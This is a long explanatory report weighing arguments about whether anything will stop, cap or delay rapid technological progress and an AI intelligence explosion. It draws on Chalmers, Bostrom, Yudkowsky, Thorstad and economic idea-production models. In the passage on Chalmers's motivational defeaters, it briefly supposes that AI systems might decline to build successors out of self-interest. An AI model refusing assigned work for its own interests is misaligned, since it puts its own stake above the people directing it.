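# Will anything obstruct rapid technological progress? The arguments, and the evidence that would count

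## The claim, and what would count as an obstruction

Many arguments about catastrophic risk assume that technology will keep advancing fast, and that within decades, or at most a few centuries, it will do things that no human or group of humans can do. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual example, since machines that do research could speed up work on everything else, but the assumption also covers biotechnology, nanotechnology and other future technologies. An obstruction is anything that stops rapid progress, caps it, or delays it by years.

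People have proposed many possible obstructions. Electricity, chips or data could run short. Ideas could get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. Governments could ban the work, or a war could destroy the factories. Some people who raise these worries can say how the obstruction would work, how much it would slow progress and when. Others feel that something is bound to get in the way but cannot say what. "Fear of the unknown" is a fair name for a worry that has no mechanism, size or date and that no observation would refute.

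The risk arguments openly rely on the assumption. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) begins with "accelerating technological progress", which he thought might be carrying humanity towards a critical phase. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His later paper *The Future of Humanity* (2009) traces the most severe risks of this century to technologies that people expect but do not yet have: viruses as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV, weapons from molecular nanotechnology, and superintelligent machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies,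 races for resources in space, and digital beings with moral claims.

Some risks depend on the assumption more than others. Nuclear war requires no new technology, an engineered pandemic requires some, and superintelligence requires a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on progress being fast as well as extensive, because the same inventions spread over a hundred years would look much more like ordinary history.

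### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for expecting rapid progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

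The philosopher David Chalmers later took the argument apart to see what it needs. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him set aside the question of whether such systems would be conscious. His argument then runs:

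1. Humans will build AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ within a few centuries, absent defeaters.

For the step to AI, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate design should produce it faster. For the step to AI+, he argued that people can usually improve on the method that produced a piece of software. Brain emulation is an exception, since a more faithful copy of a brain is not a cleverer one. The step to AI++ comes from Good and rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design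 intelligent systems. If each generation is δ times as intelligent as its maker, a hundredfold gain takes log<sub>δ</sub> 100 generations, or 49 if each gain is 10 per cent.

Chalmers chose cautious timescales. He allowed centuries for the first step alone, while many advocates had spoken of decades for the whole sequence. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

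In Chalmers's published paper, the "defeaters" in "absent defeaters" are things that prevent intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be a defeater. A discovery that nobody can build anything cleverer than a human could not, because it would show that one of the premises is false. The phrase looks like an escape clause, and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took it for one in a piece on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, written after he heard Chalmers speak, but the paper's definition is narrower than that reading suggests.

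Chalmers therefore needed a wider word, "obstacle", and he sorted obstacles by the part of the argument they would break.

A structural obstacle means that no capacity amplifies itself in the way the argument requires. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers took diminishing returns more seriously than either possibility. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a 5 per cent gain, then a 2.5 per cent gain. Even if this pattern continued forever, the compounded gain would be only about 21 per cent.

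A correlation obstacle means that some capacity does explode, but not one that matters much. Gains in programming ability might lead to further gains for many generations while the ability to solve scientific problems, wage war or make peace barely improves.

A manifestation obstacle stops anyone from using a capacity that exists. These obstacles are the defeaters in the strict sense. Chalmers called them situational when circumstances are to blame, as with a global war or an energy shortage, and motivational when the will is missing. Most people might lose the wish to build AI+, or a government might forbid it. AI+ systems might also decline to build their successors, by design or out of self-interest. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not block the research, because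 a foreign power might then get there first.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon give a more practical list in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). Their "speed bumps" on the road to AI are an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the depletion of low-hanging fruit, societal collapse, and disinclination. Their "accelerators" are more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentives, and the advantage of being first. Progress can still be fast despite a real obstruction if an accelerator outweighs it. Evidence that chips are getting harder to improve, for example, is not enough to show that progress overall will be slow.

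### Stops, ceilings and delays

Chalmers's classes sort obstacles by cause, but not by how much progress would be lost or for how long, which is usually what matters for risk. A stop ends progress because the effort ends. Under a ceiling, the effort continues but the results level off. A delay slows progress for some years and then passes. People often confuse these when they argue, citing evidence of a delay, such as a chip shortage, as support for a ceiling.

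Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" helps to distinguish a ceiling from a stop or a delay. It is the boldest form of the long-run claim, and it holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A ceiling would contradict the conjecture. It would exist if some capability that physics allows were too difficult to reach however long people tried, or if a workable route to it stayed open and nobody ever took it. A stop would not contradict the conjecture, because the condition of continued effort would no longer be met, and neither would a delay.

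Bostrom saw no sign that physical law would impose a ceiling a little above the present level of technology. Anyone arguing for a ceiling would have to show a difficulty that nobody can break into feasible steps, because a long series of feasible steps, even hard ones, only takes a long time. His example is enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers could neither build by trial and error nor test part by part. Barriers of this sort would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike, which suits his subject, any technology that would transform the human condition. For many of the risk arguments, a ceiling on AI alone would be enough.

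A stop to technological progress has to be global and permanent. Bostrom asked what would make enough people want a deliberate halt, how that unwillingness to continue would reach every country and every underground movement, and how it would last for tens of thousands of years. He also found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but that would make it impossible ever to rebuild an advanced civilisation. If he is right, most of the candidates other than extinction would delay progress for a long time but not end it.

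He also suggested asking anyone who doubts that some technology will arrive whether they doubt its feasibility or only the timescale. For example, do they think it won't arrive within 50 years, or that it won't arrive even within 10,000?

The same question applies to enthusiasts' arguments. *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, an essay on Magnus Vinding's website, points out that a good argument that AI will one day dominate the future does not show that it will do so soon or suddenly. The essay adds that trends in computer hardware and economic growth are evidence against such rapid change.

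A ten-year delay makes almost no difference to Chalmers's conclusion, which allows for centuries. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't weaken his reasoning about what would follow from such a machine. Ten years matters a great deal to a government, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse list work that people could do beforehand: building and testing AI tools for sounder reasoning, deal-making and advice on decisions; removing the bureaucracy that keeps advanced AI out of government; and designing institutions for the rights of digital beings and for property claims in space. Much of this takes years, so an extra decade could determine whether it is ready in time, provided people use the decade to do it.

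A delay can also refute a claim that gives a date. Someone who predicts a catastrophe by 2030 is wrong if the technology that would cause it comes in 2040. If the danger comes from the pace of progress, it matters whether the delay postpones the burst of progress or stretches it out. A century of progress in five years is twenty times the ordinary rate, and stretching it over fifteen years reduces that to nearly seven times, which is slower but still very fast.

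### Elasticities, bottlenecks and likelihood ratios

Much of the evidence on ceilings and delays comes from economists, so this report uses a few of their terms. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If buying 10 per cent more computing power raises a laboratory's rate of discovery by 3 per cent, the elasticity is 0.3.

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, like butter and margarine in a cake. They are complements when each is of little use alone, like left and right shoes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the plentiful input can replace the scarce one, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck that limits output however abundant the other becomes.

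The difference can be very large. Suppose AI researchers and chips for experiments are two inputs of equal weight in the textbook formula for combining inputs (the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function), and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the chips stay fixed. If σ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, and no number of additional researchers can take it past double. So a shortage of chips could be a severe obstruction or a mild one, depending on σ, which has to be estimated.

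Estimates are evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong evidence is. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 16 is strong support for the hypothesis, while a ratio of 1 means the observation has no bearing on the question. To update a belief, a person writes it as odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio.

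The procedure, which comes from Bayesian statistics, fails for anyone who starts at 0 or 100 per cent, because multiplying cannot change either probability. Good's "unquestionably" is a little out of character, because he was a Bayesian and, according to a Gizmodo article, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new evidence could still change his mind.

### A test for worries, and for confidence

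Chalmers said that people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion should say exactly where they think the argument for it fails, and that proponents should argue that no such obstacle will appear. A more definite test has four parts. Someone with a well-founded worry about an obstruction can name its mechanism, size, and date, and an observation that would refute the worry.

A forecaster might say, "From 2028, a shortage of grid connections will hold the growth of AI computing power below 20 per cent a year. If it grows faster than that in 2029, I was wrong." This may well be false, but everyone will know by the end of 2029. The claim that "something always gets in the way" is harder to test. No single year of progress can count for much against it, since an obstruction could still come the next year.

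Some arithmetic, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose someone gives an obstruction a 30 per cent probability. If there is none, progress has a 95 per cent chance of continuing through the coming year. That chance is 20 per cent if the obstruction is real and has a date within the year, and 90 per cent if it is real but vague, because it could then arrive at any time.

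Of 1,000 possible worlds, 300 contain the dated obstruction. Progress continues for a year in 60 of those and in 665 of the other 700, so the obstruction is present in 60 of the 725 worlds where progress continues, or about 8 per cent. The same calculation for the vague obstruction gives 270 of 935, or about 29 per cent.

| Worry | Belief at the start | Chance that progress continues if the worry is right | Belief after a year of continued progress | Belief after a slowdown |
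|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated obstruction | 30% | 20% | 8% | 87% |
| Vague obstruction | 30% | 90% | 29% | 46% |

A slowdown has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the dated worry but only 2 in favour of the vague one, so the vague worry gains less support from a slowdown as well as losing less from continued progress. If each year counts as a separate trial with the same odds, it would take about 29 straight years of progress to reduce the probability of the vague worry to the level the dated one reaches after a single year.

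The vague worry could still be true. Something nobody has thought of may obstruct progress, and 29 per cent is a substantial probability. But events will hardly change that probability, so it needs other support, such as a count of how often comparable technologies have stalled. A base rate of that kind could justify starting at 30 per cent, but a feeling of unease could not.

The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees in advance on what "progress continues" means. Test scores, the speed of real work and economic growth can diverge in the same year, and someone who picks a measure afterwards can use it to justify whatever they already believed.

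People who are confident that the path is clear have to meet the same standard. "Human ingenuity will find a way" has no mechanism, size or date either. They should be able to say what will drive progress, how fast, by when, and what result would change their mind. Suppose an optimist allows for setbacks by saying that, even on a clear path, progress continues in only 60 years out of 100. A slowdown now raises the dated worry from 30 per cent to only 46, where before it rose to 87. But the allowance also makes continued progress weaker evidence of a clear path, so a year of it lowers the worry only to 12.5 per cent, where before it fell to 8.

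## Arguments from first principles

Anyone confident that nothing will obstruct rapid progress has to explain what will keep it going. The usual answer is that human intelligence is far below the maximum possible, that people could exceed it in several ways, and that whoever does so first stands to gain enormously.

### The case for a clear path

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) argues that human thought is far slower than physics allows. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at no more than 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation also gives off roughly a million times more heat than thermodynamics requires. So thought could in principle run at least a million times faster without exotic hardware. At that speed, a year of thinking would take about 31 seconds.

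In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers said it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of what computation can do. Even if it had, he thought speed and numbers might be enough to produce intelligence far beyond ours. He argued that a being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be at least as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs.

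His routes to human-level AI include copying the brain in software, evolving intelligence artificially, and machine learning. His conclusion needs only one of them to be sound. For brain emulation, he roughly estimated that simulating single cells and their connections would take until the end of this century, the remaining structure another century, and a body and surroundings a third. He trusted the argument from evolution less after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on almost no planets, the beings who wondered about it would still find themselves on one where it had. Their own existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Octopuses are better evidence because their intelligence evolved separately.

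Incentives matter because they lead people to look for ways around obstacles. A firm with billions at stake might try to remove whatever is slowing its progress. Nuclear material doesn't respond this way. As Yudkowsky remarks, if an engineer pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into a heap of uranium, the uranium won't push it back out.

He also uses uranium to introduce the main question, which he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. When a system uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence, does each gain lead to another at least as large? In the first human-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of k = 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

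If k is below 1, an AI's self-improvement dies out. This happens if returns are logarithmic, because each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount, so reinvesting the gains soon achieves almost nothing. If k is a little above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. If k is well above 1 on short timescales, an AI can improve itself a great deal before anyone can build a new chip factory.

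Yudkowsky thinks that history rules out most of the growth curves in which progress fizzles out. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human engineers have made chips exponentially faster with brains that did not improve. If the engineers ran on the chips they designed, a naive calculation has computing speed double in 18 months, then in 9, then in 4.5, and reach infinity after 36. He doesn't take that result literally, but he does expect progress to speed up, since it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to design at exactly the moment when AIs took over designing them. This is a good argument against a sudden jump in difficulty, but a weaker one against difficulty that has been growing faster all along.

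In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to grow 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Their model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find and for diminishing returns from adding researchers in parallel. They round the figure up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to account for the drag from physical experiments and equipment, which brings the requirement to 10,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own software, but AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year. Over the decade, that is ten million-fold growth, a thousand times the 10,000-fold requirement.

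MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think that the need for experiments won't use up this margin. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. With so much thinking available, it would also be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research on choosing and analysing the most useful experiments. Even so, the factor of ten is an assumption, and the argument depends heavily on it. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments (σ below 1), then beyond some point more thinking adds almost nothing, even if there is a thousandfold surplus of it. The decade also begins only when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that within two decades, but they base this on extending trends, and first principles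 can't establish that those trends will continue.

### Thorstad's five grounds

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that AI will improve its own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He also sets aside weaker economic claims about AI, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. So even if his argument is right, there could still be a lot of rapid progress.

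Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Many things grow fast for a while and then level off. In a famous model from 1960, world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had. The actual population in 2026 is about 8 billion. By Thorstad's own figures, though, the growth he questions need not be extraordinary. Something that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty, which is well within Chalmers's "decades". The objection is much more damaging to the model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

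The next argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, leaving the harder ones, and a cleverer angler doesn't change that. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had earlier raised a version of this objection to Chalmers, pointing out that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain in every generation, and that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods, whereas McDermott imagined them extending an old one. But a critic can still deny that the gains will be as large as Chalmers stipulates. Chalmers more or less acknowledged this, saying that he had no knockdown argument and that the outcome might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on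 that thesis.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was that a relatively small difference in ability meant Turing could design a computer while an average human could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. He also argues that the example conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. The 2012 reply repeats the claim about design ability but adds no evidence for it.

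The reply contains a parody that illustrates the problem. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley had remarked that the argument about designing AI might also apply to teaching people. So Chalmers rewrote Good's argument with a "superteacher", who could teach even better teachers, until a "teaching explosion" left ordinary education far behind. He doubted that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and he suspected that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. AI designers can change the system that learns, which teachers can't. This difference makes higher returns plausible for AI, but we can't infer from it how high they would be.

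Thorstad bases his argument about bottlenecks on a fact about algorithms. If nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. He concludes that a single process that can't be sped up would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. But his example shows only a limit on speed, and a tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of progress into a decade. The limit depends on how much of the work can't be sped up. If it were a third, the limit would be threefold. Chalmers's reply doesn't address this argument, because it counts resource limitations among the defeaters that it assumes are absent.

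The next argument is that physical limits will slow progress. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together risks overheating, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any path to better AI to run into limits of this kind, and growth to slow while people look for a way past them. Nobody in this debate denies that there are limits. Yudkowsky derives his millionfold speed-up by comparing brains with physical limits, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that feedback loops eventually level off. They disagree about how much progress is possible within those limits, and settling that requires measurement.

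The last ground is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, about 33 million-fold, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. If intelligence works like that, he argues, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

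This holds for only some kinds of less-than-proportional growth. He is right if intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, but if it rises with the square root, computing power that doubles every year still makes intelligence grow exponentially, doubling every two years. The conclusion also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On the Elo scale used in chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

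Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had yet. One candidate, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models can generally complete, which in early 2025 was doubling about every seven months. On their figures, the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold in the same seven months, and algorithms improved too. So task length grew exponentially even though it grew less than proportionally to its inputs, as Thorstad would expect. This doesn't settle whether task length measures intelligence.

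He also takes apart Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, meaning one that lasts minutes, hours or days. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving an AI by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement requires:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes the rate proportional to *I*² and sends intelligence to infinity in a finite time. To justify this assumption, he supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant,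 since by 2014 doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research as in 1971. That removes the historical support for Bostrom's assumption, but the figures are for chips, so they don't measure how fast AI software is getting harder to improve.

### Undefined terms, a proof and a simulation

Pigliucci complained that the argument relies on terms it never defines, especially "intelligence". Chalmers's 2012 reply to commentators, who didn't include Pigliucci, addresses some similar complaints. When Daniel Dennett said that human concerns would distort any measure of intelligence humans devised, Chalmers answered that the measure would at least capture something humans care about. He told critics who feared that AI would lack real understanding that they could replace "intelligence" with "understanding" and run the same argument.

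The substitution is fair as long as the new quantity also helps to build the next system. Pigliucci still has a point, as the 33 million-fold figure shows. The quantity that grows with transistor counts may not be the one needed to design better AI, and an argument that uses one word for both can seem to prove more than it does.

Selmer Bringsjord tried to prove that AI running on ordinary computers can never lead to AI far beyond human level (AI++). He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes something no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, and the proof gives no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it.

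Jesse Prinz argued that progress will be stopped. If an intelligence explosion is likely, it has probably happened already, and humans are probably simulations whose superintelligent creators will destroy them before they become a threat. Chalmers had some sympathy with the premise, but he thought that such creators would run millions of simulations at a time, mostly unwatched, and collect statistics at the end. He also thought they could probably keep anything dangerous from leaking out. Prinz also worried that disease, environmental destruction or weapons would destroy humanity first. Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and repeated that his conclusion holds "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing prevents it. That condition protects his conclusion but doesn't help estimate how likely progress is to be stopped.

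### Counting obstacles and counting routes

Someone could accept every one of these replies and still expect an obstacle nobody has thought of. Arithmetic gives this view some support, because at least one obstacle can be likely even when each is unlikely. If ten possible obstacles each have an independent 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 65 per cent.

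To obstruct progress, obstacles have to block every route. Suppose there are three routes, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 12.5 per cent.

If the obstacles share a cause, the two results change in opposite directions. If all ten obstacles come from one cause, so that they arrive together or not at all, the chance of at least one falls to 10 per cent. If one cause closes all three routes or none of them, the chance of losing all three rises to 50 per cent. The middle column of the table shows the results if a single shared cause and complete independence are equally likely.

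| | All independent | Even chance of a shared cause | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten obstacles turns up | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| All three routes fail | 12.5% | 31% | 50% |

Brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning all need large amounts of computing power. Artificial evolution might need the most. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that natural selection went through between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> organisms before it produced humans. A lasting shortage of chips would hurt all three routes, and so would a world war or an effective global ban. Treating the routes as independent therefore overstates the chance that at least one will succeed.

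The two calculations can be combined. Suppose each of the three routes has ten independent obstacles of its own, each with a 10 per cent chance of closing it. Each route then fails 65 per cent of the time, and all three fail 28 per cent of the time. One more obstacle, with a 10 per cent chance of closing all three routes at once, raises the chance that all three fail to 35 per cent.

Nobody knows how many unidentified obstacles there are. A pessimist who splits each of the ten into two, but leaves every probability at 10 per cent, raises the chance that at least one is real from 65 to 88 per cent. An optimist who splits machine learning into eight variants, and so counts ten routes, gets a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them fail. Neither result reflects new evidence. If a 10 per cent obstacle consists of two independent parts of equal size, each part has a probability of about 5 per cent,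 and the total doesn't change. The optimist's eight variants would mostly fail for the same reasons, so they aren't eight independent routes.

The 65 per cent also doesn't measure how bad the obstruction would be. Suppose each obstacle would delay progress by two years and the delays add up. The average delay is then 10 × 0.1 × 2, or two years, whether or not the obstacles share a cause. If a shared cause makes them all occur together or not at all, the delay only becomes more variable, with a 90 per cent chance of no delay and a 10 per cent chance of twenty years.

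### When ignorance is a reason to expect delay

People can sometimes reasonably expect a delay without knowing what will cause it. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people estimated when they would finish their Christmas shopping. They were far too optimistic, and picturing the details made their estimates worse. Asking when they had finished the year before gave a more realistic answer. People who plan a project and know it in detail make the same mistake, and their estimates are less accurate than those of experienced outsiders who only know how similar projects went.

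If a company says its new chip plant will open in three years, but most comparable plants opened late, the sensible forecast is more than three years. We can forecast a delay without knowing its cause, such as a burst pipe or a missing permit. The record of earlier projects supplies a base rate for estimating how long the delay will be and when the plant will open.

A forecast that extends a trend, by contrast, already allows for unforeseen problems. Moore's law reflects what engineers achieved over the past fifty years despite failed designs and late factories. Lowering a forecast based on it to allow for unforeseen problems counts them twice, unless there is reason to think the coming ones will be worse. Without such a reason, not knowing what problems lie ahead gives no more grounds for forecasting below the trend than above it.

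Past cases also offer little help when people can't agree which ones are comparable. For the "singularity", the inventor Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law. The economist Robin Hanson used four earlier jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and concluded that after the next one, the economy would double every week to every month. A commenter online used "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of 0 per cent. Yudkowsky complained that such arguments end with each person insisting on their own reference class and leaving the discussion. He suspects that when everyone finds a different comparison obvious, the new case is too unlike the old ones for any of the comparisons to be reliable.

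Yudkowsky also cites the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that a pattern seen under one set of conditions may not hold when those conditions change. For example, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted once the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it. Similarly, Moore's law held while humans did the research. Yudkowsky infers that AIs doing the research would beat the trend, though the critique by itself implies only that the old trend is a poor guide.

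Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent system would seek out the useful possibilities nobody had foreseen and ignore the useless ones, so the unknown should raise estimates of what it could do. He also recognized that an argument from possibilities nobody has imagined seems impossible to defeat, which makes it insensitive to reality. Arguments based on fear of the unknown have the same flaw.

### Who has to prove what

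Thorstad thinks that those who predict an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof, and that their claim deserves low credence until they meet it. He put this more strongly in the working paper of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), where he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence". In the published abstract, he calls the assumptions "undersupported".

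In Bayesian terms, a burden of proof is a low starting probability. Someone who starts at 1 per cent and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 ends at about 14 per cent, while someone who starts at 10 per cent ends at 64 per cent. The right starting probability depends on the exact claim. "Intelligence will approach infinity in 18 months" should start much lower than "AI will make research ten times faster for a decade". Sceptics also bear a burden of proof if they make predictions of their own. For example, the claim that progress will level off at about the human level is rather precise and should not be assumed.

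It takes less evidence to justify preparing for rapid progress than to predict it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they can't be sure of an intelligence explosion this century. They point out that little would be lost by much of the preparation if the explosion never came, and that preparation can come too late, just as it is too late to buy home insurance once there is smoke under the kitchen door. Chalmers thought that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

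If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm if an explosion happened, it is worth taking at any probability above 2 per cent. A sceptic can accept that calculation and remain just as sceptical. Thorstad would question the estimate of 50 units. Safety methods for the logic-based AI of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to today's deep learning, and work done now might be just as irrelevant to whatever comes next. Later generations will also know more and have more money to spend. If the precaution would prevent only 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The cost may also be higher than it looks, since he thinks belief in the singularity helped draw charitable money away from global health.

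The more drastic a precaution is, and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start training civil servants to use AI, which would be useful even if progress slowed. At the other extreme, Thorstad mentions people who might choose to have their brains scanned or frozen while they are still alive, in the hope that a coming singularity will let them live on in digital form. Both procedures are fatal, so choosing either would require strong evidence about when the singularity will happen.

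## Economic models of bottlenecks

Thorstad expects bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to stop an intelligence explosion, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a huge surplus of research effort to overcome both obstacles. Economists have equations for both obstacles. These give the conditions under which the obstacles would stop an explosion, in terms of quantities that people can try to measure, but they don't settle who is right.

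### Jones's idea equation

Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains its parts. Written as a growth rate, it is:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β is above 0, so each advance makes the next one harder to find.

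Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 1.5. Each time technology doubles, it then takes four times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before. If it grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows steadily at 2 per cent a year. Jones explained steady growth by arguing that better technology had allowed the population to grow, and that a larger population kept technology advancing even though ideas were getting harder to find.

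Growth can accelerate once AI does the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The outcome then depends on the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

In the example *r* is 0.5. Doubling technology doubles the number of AI researchers, but keeping growth steady would take four times as many, so growth still fades, though more slowly than with a fixed staff. Growth is steady if *r* is exactly 1. If β were 0.375, *r* would be 2. Steady growth would then need only 1.4 times as many researchers after each doubling, so each doubling would take 77 per cent as long as the last. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would take about 4.4 years in total.

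Ideas get harder to find in all of these cases, including the one where progress accelerates. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, such as Thorstad's fishing pond, is therefore not enough to show that AI progress will fade. A critic has to argue that *r* is below 1, and published estimates fall both above and below 1.

The equation also can't produce a ceiling, because technology eventually passes any given level even when growth fades. Ord points out that this is a by-product of the formula, and that slightly more flexible equations level off easily. So the idea equation is useful for arguing about delays, but anyone who uses it assumes that diminishing returns never halt progress.

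### Weak links

The equation also treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

One way to model bottlenecks is to divide work into tasks, some of which machines can do and some of which they can't. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did this for the whole economy in a 2017 paper on AI and growth. They concluded that bottlenecks could hold growth back even after extensive automation, but that growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

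Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

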